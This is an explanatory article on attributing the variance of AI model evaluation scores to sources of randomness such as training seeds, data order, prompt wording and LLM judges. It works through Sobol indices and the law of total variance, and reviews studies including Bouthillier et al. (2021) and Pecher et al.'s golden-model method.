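# How Much Each Source of Randomness Contributes to the Variance of Model Evaluation Results

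## What it means to divide up the variance of a score

Repeating a benchmark evaluation of an AI model usually gives a different score. Part of the spread comes from arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, the order in which it saw its training examples, the exact wording of a test prompt, and the model that graded the answers. Researchers want to know what fraction of the spread each choice causes. They borrow the arithmetic from the analysis of variance, which dates from the 1920s, and from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a computer model's output divides among its inputs.

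A coding agent's score can vary between runs even when its settings stay the same. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues in which automated tests check each repair. With identical settings in every run, the open model Qwen3-32B in a scaffold called R2E-Gym resolved an average of 22.3% of the issues, ranging from 19.8% in the worst run to 25.2% in the best. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters when the model picks its next word, was zero. In theory, that setting removes the chance entirely. Across all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the gap between the best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage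 points. Gaps this large could account for published improvements of two or three points, which often come from one run each.

### Sources of randomness and the reference model

A source of randomness is any arbitrary choice in training or evaluation that could have gone otherwise, and a configuration is one state of it, such as one particular ordering of the data. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) calls such a source a "randomness factor". The factors it lists for training are the choice of which samples get labels, the split into training and test data, the order of the data, and the initialisation of the weights. For in-context learning, where a few labelled examples go into the prompt and no weights change, it adds the choice of those examples. The effects can be large. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*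 (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) cites cases where reordering the examples in a prompt takes a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. Of the 415 papers the survey covers, 254 only acknowledge the problem.

Evaluation has its own sources of randomness, and some are easy to miss. Many chat systems insert today's date into the system prompt (the hidden instructions ahead of the user's message). In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only that date and compared the resulting spread in scores with the spread from each of five other sources. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and expressed each spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

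| Source | Configurations | Coefficient of variation of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden date | every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 shuffles | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 1 to 128, in powers of 2 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 formats | 0.52% |
| GPU model | 3 models | 0.48% |

When another language model grades the answers, it is also a source of variance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini reversed its verdicts on repeated trials at a rate of 13.9% at temperature 1, and still 7.9% at temperature 0.

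The table ranks six sources but gives no fractions, because calculating a fraction requires a total. Researchers get this total from a reference model, which Pecher and colleagues call a "golden model". A reference model is the same pipeline run many times with every source varied at once, and the spread of its scores is the total. The name "golden model" is a little unfortunate, because the model is neither especially good nor a ground truth. The total also depends on which sources researchers include. If they leave out prompt wording, the total shrinks and the fraction of every other source grows, although nothing about those sources has changed.

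### Splitting the variance of four scores

Suppose a pipeline has only two sources, initialisation and data order, with two configurations each. The four possible runs give these scores:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation A | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Initialisation B | 86 | 82 | 84 |
| Column mean | 83 | 83 | 83 |

For now, we assume that these are the only configurations, that they are equally likely, and that rerunning a cell returns the same score. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The distances from the mean of 83 are −3, +1, +3 and −1, and their squares are 9, 1, 9 and 1, so the total variance is 5.

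The law of total variance splits it in two. For a score Y and any one source X,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

where E means "average" and the bar means "with X held at a given configuration". The first term is the variance of the group means, the second is the average variance inside the groups. Take initialisation as X. The row means 82 and 84 have variance 1, each row has an internal variance of 4, and 1 + 4 = 5. With data order as X, the column means are both 83 and have variance 0. The variance inside the first column (80 and 86) is 9, inside the second (84 and 82) it is 1, and these average to 5.

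Holding the data order at its first configuration removes one source of randomness, yet the variance rises from 5 to 9. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) warn of this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, the standard textbook of the field. Fixing a source at one value can increase the variance, and only the average variance over all its values has to be at or below the total. This is a problem for the most common experiment, the one-at-a-time design, in which a researcher varies one source and holds the others at a single configuration. A researcher who varies the initialisation under order 1 measures a variance of 9, while one who picked order 2 measures 1, even though both have done the experiment correctly.

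To see where the disagreement comes from, one has to break up the scores themselves. The method is the ANOVA decomposition, also called the Hoeffding decomposition. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, traces it from Fisher and Mackenzie's partition of variance over a finite grid of factors (1923) to Hoeffding's extension to general functions (1948), with a separate derivation by the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ in 1969. For two sources it reads

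Y = f₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₁₂(X₁, X₂)

Here f₀ is the overall mean. The main effect f₁ is the average score for a given configuration of source 1, minus f₀, and f₂ is the same for source 2. The interaction f₁₂ is whatever remains. In the example, f₀ is 83, the main effect of initialisation is −1 for A and +1 for B, and the main effect of data order is zero for both orders. The score of 80 in the first cell is therefore 83 − 1 + 0 − 2, where the −2 is the interaction. Row by row, the interactions are −2, +2, +2 and −2. Moving from order 1 to order 2 raises the score by four points under initialisation A and lowers it by four under B, so the column means are equal.

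Each piece averages to zero over each of its own sources. When one squares the equation and averages, all the products of different pieces therefore vanish, and the variances simply add:

Var(Y) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂, which here is 5 = 1 + 0 + 4

Four fifths of the variance comes from the interaction between the two sources. With more sources, the variance divides into more pieces, one for each source, each pair, each triple and so on. Three sources give 7 pieces, and ten give 1,023. The pieces add up to the total variance only if the sources are independent (*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, 2018). Experimenters can usually ensure this by sampling each source separately.

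The hidden-date data show a pattern similar to the example's second column. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for dates that help or hurt models in general and found none. They compared pairs of models on the same multiple-choice dataset, and both accuracies fell on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the choice of model as a second factor, the date has almost no main effect and affects scores almost entirely through its interaction with the model. Averaging over many models would hide this effect, even though it reorders the leaderboard from one day to the next.

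### Main share and total share

Two fractions summarise the decomposition for each source:

Main share of source i = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Total share of source i = E[Var(Y | all sources except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A source's main share is the part of the variance it causes on its own, averaged over the other sources. Its total share adds every interaction it takes part in. These shares are called the first-order and total Sobol indices, and *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) defines both.

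Initialisation has a main share of 1/5, or 20%. Its total share uses the variance across initialisations with the data order held fixed. As before, this variance is 9 for one data order and 1 for the other. The average is 5, so the total share is 5/5, or 100%. Data order has a main share of 0/5, or 0%, and a total share of 4/5, or 80%.

| | Main effect variance | Interaction variance | Main share | Total share |
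| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation | 1 | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| Data order | 0 | 4 | 0% | 80% |
| Sum of shares | | | 20% | 180% |

Neither column of shares sums to 100%, and neither should. The main shares leave the interaction out, so they fall short whenever there is one. The total shares count the interaction once for initialisation and again for data order. Owen gives the general rule, which is that the total shares sum to the variance of each piece times the number of sources in it, divided by the total variance. Here that is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.8. A three-way interaction would count three times. Only when the sources do not interact at all do both columns sum to one, and then they are identical. (A different set of fractions, the Shapley effects, gives each source a single non-negative number and always sums to one, Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance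 reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, explain.)

Saltelli and colleagues give a less contrived example of a main share of zero than the two-by-two table. Their output is a sum of four products, each a random weight times a random variable, and the variables centre on zero. The fourth weight has a main share of exactly zero because the variable it multiplies is positive as often as negative, so the product averages to zero whatever the weight's value. Its total share is 58%. Over all eight inputs, the main shares sum to 0.20 and the total shares to 1.80, the same sums as in the two-by-two table. The match is partly luck, but in both cases all the interactions are between pairs, so the total shares count the remaining 0.80 twice.

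Which share to look at depends on the purpose, and Saltelli and colleagues distinguish two. Someone who can fix only one source, and wants to reduce the variance as much as possible on average, should choose the one with the largest main share. In the example, fixing the initialisation reduces the variance from 5 to 4, while fixing the data order leaves it at 5 on average (9 or 1, depending on which order is fixed). Someone who wants to leave a source out of the study altogether should check that its total share is near zero, because a main share of zero is not enough.

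Sobol′ bounds the error from ignoring a source. Suppose a researcher fixes the source at one configuration and treats the resulting scores as if they held for all configurations. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the total variance, is at least the source's total share. For a randomly chosen configuration, this fraction is less than three times the total share with probability above one half. In the example, fixing the data order gives a mean squared error of 8 and the total variance is 5, so the fraction is 1.6, twice the total share of 0.8.

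With ten sources, each source's main-effect and total shares can be estimated without computing all 1,023 pieces. Owen describes the usual method, which uses pairs of runs. In one kind of pair, the runs share the configuration of the source under study and draw everything else afresh, and the covariance of their scores estimates the source's main-effect variance. In the other kind, the runs share everything except that source, and half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance counted in its total share. This gives two numbers per source, or twenty for ten sources, which is the summary that Saltelli and colleagues recommend.

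Sensitivity analysts mostly study deterministic programs, which return the same output for the same inputs. In evaluation, however, the outputs of the coding agents varied for the same inputs even at temperature zero, and so did the judges' outputs. The variation that remains when every listed source is fixed acts as one more source, and an experiment needs more than one run per cell of the table to separate it from interaction between the sources.

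### Why standard deviations do not add

Papers usually report standard deviations, the square roots of variances, because these are in the units of the score. Each source's share has to be computed from its variance, because standard deviations of independent sources do not add up to the total standard deviation. For example, suppose two independent sources that do not interact have standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. Their variances are 9 and 16, so the total variance is 25 and the sources contribute 36% and 64% of it. The total standard deviation is 5, and dividing each source's standard deviation by it would give 60% and 80%, which add up to 140% even though the sources do not interact.

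The blog post *covariance and law of cosines* (2010) explains that the standard deviations of two independent variables combine like the short sides of a right triangle. This follows from the rule that variances of independent variables add, which *Combining variances*, a University of Stirling teaching page, calls "probably the most important statement in the whole of statistics". Small sources look bigger when compared by standard deviation instead of variance, because a source with 10% of the variance has a standard deviation 32% as large as the total standard deviation.

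The six coefficients of variation from the hidden-date comparison show the size of the mistake. They add up to 3.9%, but if the six sources were independent and did not interact, varying all of them together would give about 1.6%, the square root of the summed squares. The date would account for 23% of that variance and the GPU model for 9%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the sources are independent and do not interact. Each coefficient comes from varying one source with the rest held fixed, and the two-by-two table shows that the result can change ninefold depending on the configuration at which the rest are fixed.

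One subtracts standard deviations the same way one adds them, by squaring them first. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) does this for a system that explains how an AI model classifies tissue slides. One language-model call turns the system's findings into text, which the researchers call templating, and a second call judges the text. The researchers froze the underlying model and reran both calls 20 times, which gave a standard deviation of 0.09 in the judged score. That is about as large as the 0.08 they had seen across training seeds, so much of what had looked like variation between trained models was noise from the two calls. They then froze the text as well and repeated only the judging, ten times per class, which gave a standard deviation of 0.05. By subtracting the squares, they found the variance due to templating,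 and they report that the judge contributed 39% of the variance and templating 61%.

The rounded deviations do not quite reproduce those percentages (0.05² over 0.09² is 31%, not 39%), so the split is best taken as rough. By the law of total variance, the spread that remains with the text frozen includes any interaction between text and judge, for instance if some phrasings are harder to judge consistently than others. The judge's 39% is therefore an estimate of its total share, which includes the interaction, and the text's 61% is an estimate of its main share, which does not. The two sum to 100% by construction.

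### Crossed and nested sources

Everything so far has relied on a table with every cell filled in. Two sources are crossed when each configuration of one can occur with each configuration of the other, such as initialisations and data orders, or three judges and the set of answers they all grade. A source is nested in another when each of its configurations occurs with only one configuration of the other. Sampled answers are nested in questions, since the third answer to question 7 shares only its number with the third answer to question 8. A study can contain both crossed and nested sources. In a Penn State course example, each production site belongs to a single manufacturer, so sites are nested in manufacturers, but every site can use every assembly order, so sites and orders are crossed.

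This difference determines which pieces of the variance a researcher can recover. Suppose the researcher in the example had drawn two new data orders for each initialisation, four in all, and had obtained the same four scores. The variance between rows would still be 1 and the variance within rows still 4. But with no columns to average, the researcher couldn't tell whether the 4 came from some orders being better than others or from orders suiting particular initialisations. The crossed table shows that the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 4.

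In many training programs, a single seed sets both the initialisation and the data order, so changing the seed changes both. Rerunning with many fresh seeds gives a fair estimate of the total variance from these two sources, and it is how one would build a reference model. But it cannot show what fraction of the variance comes from each source, because no two runs share an initialisation without also sharing a data order. The program has to accept a separate seed for each source to make those fractions measurable.

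The example treated its two initialisations and two orders as the only ones that exist. In practice, they would be two draws each from an enormous number. Each row mean averages only two scores, so it includes some of the interaction by chance. To estimate the variance across all initialisations, a statistician subtracts an estimate of this chance contribution from the variance of the row means. With these four scores, the standard correction gives a variance component of −6 for initialisation, which most analysts would report as zero because a variance cannot be negative. The 20% correctly describes the four runs, but four runs are far too few to estimate the same fraction for the pipeline in general.

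## Varying one source at a time: five deep-learning benchmarks in 2021

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own seed and repeated the training hundreds of times on each of five tasks. The tasks were classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), outlining objects in pictures (PascalVOC), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), determining whether one text follows from another (RTE) and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The networks ranged from a small one with a single hidden layer to the language model BERT, and the experiments took about eight GPU-years.

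### Two hundred seeds for each source

For each task, the researchers first fixed the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They then varied one source of randomness at a time: the data sample, the initialisation, the data order, the random alteration of training images (augmentation) and the random switching-off of units (dropout). For each source they trained 200 times, using a new seed for that source each time and keeping the original seeds for the others. They also trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the numerical noise of the hardware and software.

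Hyperparameter search also involves chance, so the researchers studied it in a separate experiment. They fixed the training seeds and ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials for each of three methods: random search, Bayesian optimisation, and a grid search whose grid they shifted slightly each time.

Collecting a new dataset for every run isn't feasible, so the study simulated new data with the bootstrap. It drew a training set at random from the existing examples, with replacement, and tested the network on examples left out of that draw. For CIFAR-10, it pooled the official training and test images and drew 4,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test images for each of the ten classes. The study reported every other variance as a fraction of the variance from this resampling.

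The bootstrap produced the largest variance. Initialisation generally produced less than half as much. Data order produced about as much as initialisation, as did the three search methods on average. Researchers who repeated their training usually varied only the initialisation, so they missed most of the variance. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) found that data splits also matter more than training seeds for tabular data. For example, when a random forest predicted bike rentals, the interquartile range of its test error was 0.0089 across 50 splits and 0.001 across 50 training seeds.

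Much of the data variance seems to come from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.95 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched their bootstrap results reasonably well on the three classification tasks.

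The test set also inflates the variance between training seeds. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on unlimited test data would be about a twentieth of that on the 10,000 test images. A larger test set would therefore change all of these variances and quite possibly their proportions.

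Hyperparameters look more important in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), where they caused more variation than seeds did. That sweep includes every setting tried, good or bad, while Bouthillier and colleagues compared only the best settings found by repeated searches, so the two results are compatible.

### Why the contributions do not add up

The 2021 study reports the variance from each source as a fraction of the variance from resampling the data, so "50%" means half as much variance as resampling produces, not half of the total. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the contributions are not independent and do not add up to the total variance. The 200 runs determine each standard deviation to within about 5%, but only for the one configuration at which the other sources were fixed.

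Two other studies show how far off the sum can be. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 image classifiers for each source and another 100 with all the sources varied. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes the same experiment on a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs per condition. Squaring the published standard deviations gives each source's variance as a percentage of the variance with everything varied:

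| Source varied alone | Image classifier (accuracy) | Language model (loss) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation | 78% | 86% |
| Data order | 92% | 77% |
| Data augmentation | 78% | – |
| Low-level GPU operations | 72% | – |
| Sum | about 320% | 163% |

Five runs are too few to make the exact values in the second column reliable, but sampling error cannot explain why they sum to 320%. Varying one source alone estimates its total share of the variance, including its interactions with other sources, so the sum counts each interaction once for every source in it. If the fixed configurations were typical, a sum of 320% means that each unit of variance involves, on average, about three of the four sources.

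Jordan found an even more extreme case, with 4,000 runs per condition. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when initialisation, data order and augmentation all varied. Varying only data order or only augmentation also gave about the full amount. If we treat all three total shares as 100%, then data order and augmentation contribute nothing without initialisation, either separately or as a pair. The same argument applies to the other two sources, so every main effect and pairwise interaction would be zero, and the whole variance would come from the three-way interaction.

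This happens because training is very sensitive to small changes. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch and by 10.42 points after three. The gap mostly closed by the end of training, but repeating the experiment with other weights gave nearly as much variation as all the ordinary sources combined. Any source that changes the weights even slightly causes the same divergence, so fixing the initialisation removes almost none of the variation as long as the data order still varies.

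The effect depends on how long training lasts. Jordan found that after one epoch of training, varying each source alone gave 25–40% less variance than varying all three together. Differences in training length may partly explain why earlier studies disagree about whether initialisation or data order matters more.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows the interaction more directly by crossing ten initialisations with ten data orders. When the same seed set both, its score was almost uncorrelated with the average score of that initialisation under other orders (r = −0.12) or of that order with other initialisations (r = 0.02). Some combinations scored well, but few initialisations or orders did so consistently. Each combination was run only once, so the results are evidence of an interaction but don't give a precise estimate of its size.

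This also affects the bootstrap baseline, because a new training sample changes the weights too. The variance attributed to the data therefore probably includes much of the variance that appears when only the initialisation changes. The 50% for initialisation then partly counts the same variance again.

### What averaging cannot remove

Bouthillier and colleagues wanted the fractions in order to estimate a pipeline's average score. They compare two estimators. The ideal estimator averages k runs and, for each run, redraws every source of randomness and repeats the hyperparameter search. The biased estimator searches once and uses the resulting hyperparameters in all k runs, while varying some or all of the training sources. With 200 trials per search, 100 runs require roughly 20,000 trainings for the ideal estimator and 300 for the biased one. In their experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours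 with the ideal estimator and 21 hours with the biased one.

The price of the shortcut is an error that more runs do not reduce. Write the score of run i as

Yᵢ = μ + H + Rᵢ

where μ is the pipeline's true average, H is the effect of the shared choice (here the hyperparameters), and Rᵢ is the effect of everything drawn afresh for that run, including its interactions with the shared choice. Let their variances be σ²_H and σ²_R. Summing k runs adds up k copies of H, and dividing by k gives H back unchanged. The Rᵢ differ from run to run and partly cancel. So

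Var(biased average) = σ²_H + σ²_R / k

Var(ideal average) = (σ²_H + σ²_R) / k

Suppose σ²_H is 2 and σ²_R is 8. With one run, both the ideal and the biased average have a variance of 10. With 100 runs, the ideal average has a variance of 0.1 and the biased average has a variance of 2.08. Adding more runs brings the biased average's variance closer to 2 but never below it, while the ideal average reaches 2 with five runs.

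The number of ideal runs a biased average can match is at most one divided by the main share of whatever stays fixed. This limit depends on the main share, not the total share, because interactions between the fixed and varying sources average out. If several sources stay fixed, their interactions with each other do not average out and also count towards σ²_H.

The formula converts the practical results of the 2021 study into approximate shares of the variance. When the researchers varied only the initialisation, the average of even 100 runs was equivalent to at most two ideal runs, so the fixed sources accounted for about half the variance or more on every task. When they resampled only the data, the average was equivalent to 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, it was equivalent to 2 to 100. The search's share of the variance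 therefore ranged from about half to almost none, depending on the task.

Varying more sources makes the individual runs look less consistent but makes their average more accurate. Bouthillier and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, and the formula explains it. Varying more sources moves variance from σ²_H, which averaging doesn't reduce, to σ²_R, whose contribution shrinks as k grows.

Because the runs all share the same H, the spread between them reflects only σ²_R and does not reveal the remaining error. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* combined each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in scores. The average score from fine-tuning one of those pretrained models fourteen times would still have 91% of the variance of a single run. A standard error calculated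 from the fourteen scores would be about eleven times too small.

The 2021 study has this gap as well. In three of its five tasks, every run of a task started from the same published pretrained model, because repeating the pretraining would have taken too much computation. For BERT, varying the initialisation changed only the weights of the final classifier.

### Randomising everything instead of attributing it

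From these results, Bouthillier and colleagues concluded that one should randomise as many sources as possible, which can be as simple as not setting any seeds. Their rule for comparing two algorithms also doesn't require knowing how much variance each source contributes. They estimate how often algorithm A beats algorithm B when all the sources vary, and conclude that A is better only if there is evidence that it wins more than half the time and could plausibly win more than 75% of the time. About 29 pairs of runs are enough. In simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements, while the new rule missed about 30%.

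If the total is all that matters, decomposing it looks like a waste of computing. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, prove a result that supports this view. They rewrite a code repository into N equivalent variants and run an agent K times on each. If σ² is the variance between variants and ν the average variance between runs on the same variant, the average success rate has variance

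σ²/N + ν/(NK)

For a fixed number of runs NK, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible, so the best plan is to use a new variant for every run, whatever σ² and ν are. The error can then be calculated from the success rate alone, as for coin flips, without estimating σ² or ν.

The algorithms in a comparison can share the same random choices even when every source is randomised. Raste and colleagues recommend using the same data splits for all the algorithms. In their grid of ten splits by ten training seeds, the same splits gave low errors for all the algorithms, so subtracting one algorithm's score from another's cancels most of the effect of the split. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend this kind of pairing, with new seeds for each run but the same seeds for both algorithms.

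The proof for coding agents counts only the number of runs, so it treats a new variant as costing no more than a repeat. Attribution becomes useful when the costs differ. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, study automated research, where an AI agent writes several programs to test one idea and each program runs with one or more seeds. The best number of seeds per program is

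K* = (σ_R / σ_M) × √(c_M / c_R)

where σ_M and σ_R are the standard deviations due to programs and seeds, and c_M and c_R are the costs of one program and one seed. In their data, a second seed was worthwhile only when a program cost more than about 13 times as much as a seed in one set-up, or 9.5 times in the other. Without the two standard deviations, there is no way to find these thresholds.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times each on 99 programming problems and separated the variance between problems from the variance between runs. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, so most of the budget should go to new problems. This limit can be estimated from a small pilot with two or three runs per problem, but not from a single run per problem.

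The components also matter because the same scores can be used for different purposes. The error should include the variance between problems when predicting performance on new problems, but not when measuring performance on these 99 alone. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval that treats all the runs as independent is about twice as wide as it should be for these 99 problems and half as wide as it should be for new ones.

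Attribution is hardest to replace when the source cannot practically be varied again. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise and data-order noise for language models, but retraining a large model repeatedly to measure them is too expensive. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude models that a user can only buy access to, since the user controls none of the training. Randomising everything is impossible in these cases, but a smaller study that estimates the main share of the fixed training choices can at least indicate how much error will remain, if that share is similar at the larger scale.

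## Varying one source while averaging over the others: the golden-model method

The result of a one-at-a-time experiment depends on the settings at which the researcher holds the other sources. In 2024, Pecher and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment at many different settings of the other sources and averaging the results. They compare this average with the spread of the reference model, which they call the golden model.

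Pecher and colleagues wanted to resolve a contradiction in research on in-context learning. Early studies found that reordering the examples in a prompt could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In later studies, this sensitivity disappeared when researchers selected the examples carefully instead of at random. Pecher's team suspected that the choice of examples and their order interact, and that experimenters had attributed variance to the order when it came from the choice.

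### From a table of scores to one number

The researcher picks N configurations of the source under study and M joint configurations of all the others. A joint configuration settles every other choice at once. If the source is the order of the prompt examples, for instance, each joint configuration is one data split, one set of labelled samples and one choice of examples. Running the pipeline for every pairing fills a table of scores:

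| Other sources held at | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | … | Configuration N | Row mean | Row deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint configuration 1 | r₁,₁ | r₁,₂ | … | r₁,N | mean₁ | sd₁ |
| Joint configuration 2 | r₂,₁ | r₂,₂ | … | r₂,N | mean₂ | sd₂ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Joint configuration M | rM,₁ | rM,₂ | … | rM,N | meanM | sdM |

The calculation then has five steps:

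1. Take the mean and standard deviation of the N scores in each row. Each row is an ordinary one-at-a-time experiment.
2. Average the M row deviations. This is the contributed deviation, the effect of the source under study.
3. Take the standard deviation of the M row means. This is the mitigated deviation, the joint effect of all the other sources.
4. Run the pipeline another L = N × M times, redrawing every source each time. The standard deviation of these scores is the golden model's deviation.
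5. Calculate the importance score:

importance = (contributed deviation − mitigated deviation) / golden deviation

One published case tests Flan-T5, a small language model from 2022, on the film reviews of SST2. Performance is measured by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. One source of randomness is label selection, the choice of which 1,000 training samples count as labelled. Changing the labelled samples while holding everything else fixed gave an average deviation of 2.167 points. The row means had a deviation of 0.904 and the golden model had a deviation of 2.24, so the importance of label selection is (2.167 − 0.904) / 2.24 = 0.56. The same calculation for the order of the examples gives (0.869 − 1.928) / 2.24 = −0.47.

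Pecher and colleagues call a source important if its score is above zero, meaning that it contributes more deviation than all the other sources combined. For Flan-T5 on SST2, label selection, the data split and the choice of prompt examples are all important, with scores of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.57. This would be impossible if their contributions simply added up, but each source's contributed deviation includes interactions, much as a total share does. The three contributed deviations are almost equal (2.13, 2.17 and 2.12 points), probably because changing any of these sources puts different examples into the prompt.

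### The Random and Fixed strategies

Pecher and colleagues compared their method with two common strategies, using the same number of runs for each. Under the Random strategy, the researcher redraws every source in every run and attributes the whole spread to the source under study. The Fixed strategy is the ordinary one-at-a-time design.

The table shows the standard deviations on SST2 for Flan-T5 and Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023. The golden model's standard deviation was 2.244 for Flan-T5 and 1.043 for Zephyr-7B.

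| Source | Flan-T5: Random | Fixed | New method | Zephyr-7B: Random | Fixed | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label selection | 2.517 | 2.594 | 2.167 | 1.122 | 1.004 | 0.863 |
| Data split | 2.362 | 2.480 | 2.128 | 1.185 | 0.402 | 0.664 |
| Example order | 2.131 | 3.014 | 0.869 | 1.138 | 0.957 | 0.456 |
| Example choice | 2.370 | 3.191 | 2.123 | 1.052 | 0.406 | 0.744 |

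(The paper's own comparison swaps 2.167 and 2.128 for Flan-T5. Its detailed results have them in the order shown here, which is the one that reproduces the published scores.)

The Random columns stay close to the golden deviation whatever the source, because each one measures the total deviation again. The Fixed columns vary much more. For Flan-T5, reordering the examples under one fixed configuration gave a deviation of 3.014, a third more than when everything varied. The average over many configurations was only 0.869, so the single configuration must have been unusually sensitive to order. For Zephyr-7B, the Fixed strategy underestimated the effects of the split and the choice of examples, giving about 0.4 for both when the averages were 0.664 and 0.744.

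Judgments of importance are harder to compare, because the rule depends on the strategy. For Random and Fixed, Pecher and colleagues count a source as important if its deviation is at least half the golden deviation. For their own method, the source's score must exceed zero. With Flan-T5 on SNIPS, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, the deviation from each of the four sources was 69–77% of the golden deviation. All four would pass the 50% rule, but only the order has a positive score. Some of the disagreement between strategies therefore comes from the different thresholds and would remain even if the measured deviations were identical.

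### How many rows and how many test examples

The method needs enough rows to average out the other sources. To find out how many, Pecher and colleagues reran the SST2 experiment on Flan-T5 with ten columns and different numbers of rows and test examples. These are the resulting importance scores:

| Rows | Test examples | Label selection | Data split | Example order | Example choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
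| 500 | all | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.54 | 0.57 |
| 100 | all | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.57 |
| 10 | all | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.67 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.72 | −0.78 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 500 | −0.00 | 0.63 | −0.62 | 0.14 |

Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 500 changed the scores little. Reducing the test set to 1,000 examples, about a tenth of its full size, affected the scores more than reducing the rows to ten. The score for label selection fell from 0.56 to 0.37 with the smaller test set, and with ten rows and 500 test examples label selection no longer counted as important. The data split's score stayed high throughout.

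Pecher and colleagues read this as a sign that the split affects the results most, but test-set noise is a simpler explanation. At 78% accuracy, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for 1,000 test examples. The golden deviation rose from 2.24 to 2.50 with the smaller test set, which corresponds to an added source of variation with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Because the test examples change with the split, this noise appears within each row when the split is the source under study, and it raises the contributed deviation. For any other source, the noise appears between rows and raises the mitigated deviation, which lowers the score. A small test set therefore raises the split's score relative to every other source's, even if the models behave identically.

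In their main experiments, the researchers used ten columns, 1,000 test examples, and 20 rows for in-context learning or 100 for fine-tuning. They found that six to eight columns were enough to estimate a source's own effect. They generally recommend using at least as many rows as columns, and adding more of either until the results change by less than a chosen threshold.

Twenty rows can still be too few. Each experiment's table varies all the sources, so the spread over its 200 scores should roughly match the golden deviation, whichever source is under study. For Flan-T5 on AG News, a news-topic dataset, the golden deviation was 3.09, but the spread was 0.92 in the label-selection table, 1.96 in the order table, 1.91 in the example-choice table and 5.22 in the split table. A few unlucky rows could produce differences of this size. The published scores have no confidence intervals, so small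 differences between them mean little.

### Results for in-context learning

The main experiments tested in-context learning with Flan-T5, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. The researchers ran the last three with weights compressed to 4 bits. Each prompt contained two examples per class unless stated otherwise. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are best read as a record of models from that period and a demonstration of the method.

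Pecher and colleagues report that the choice of examples was the most important source, with an average score of 0.25. That figure matches the average for the three larger models. Including Flan-T5 lowers the average of the published scores to about 0.17, because the choice of examples mattered little for Flan-T5 on datasets with more than two classes. The data split was important in about four fifths of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and label selection was important in 16 of them.

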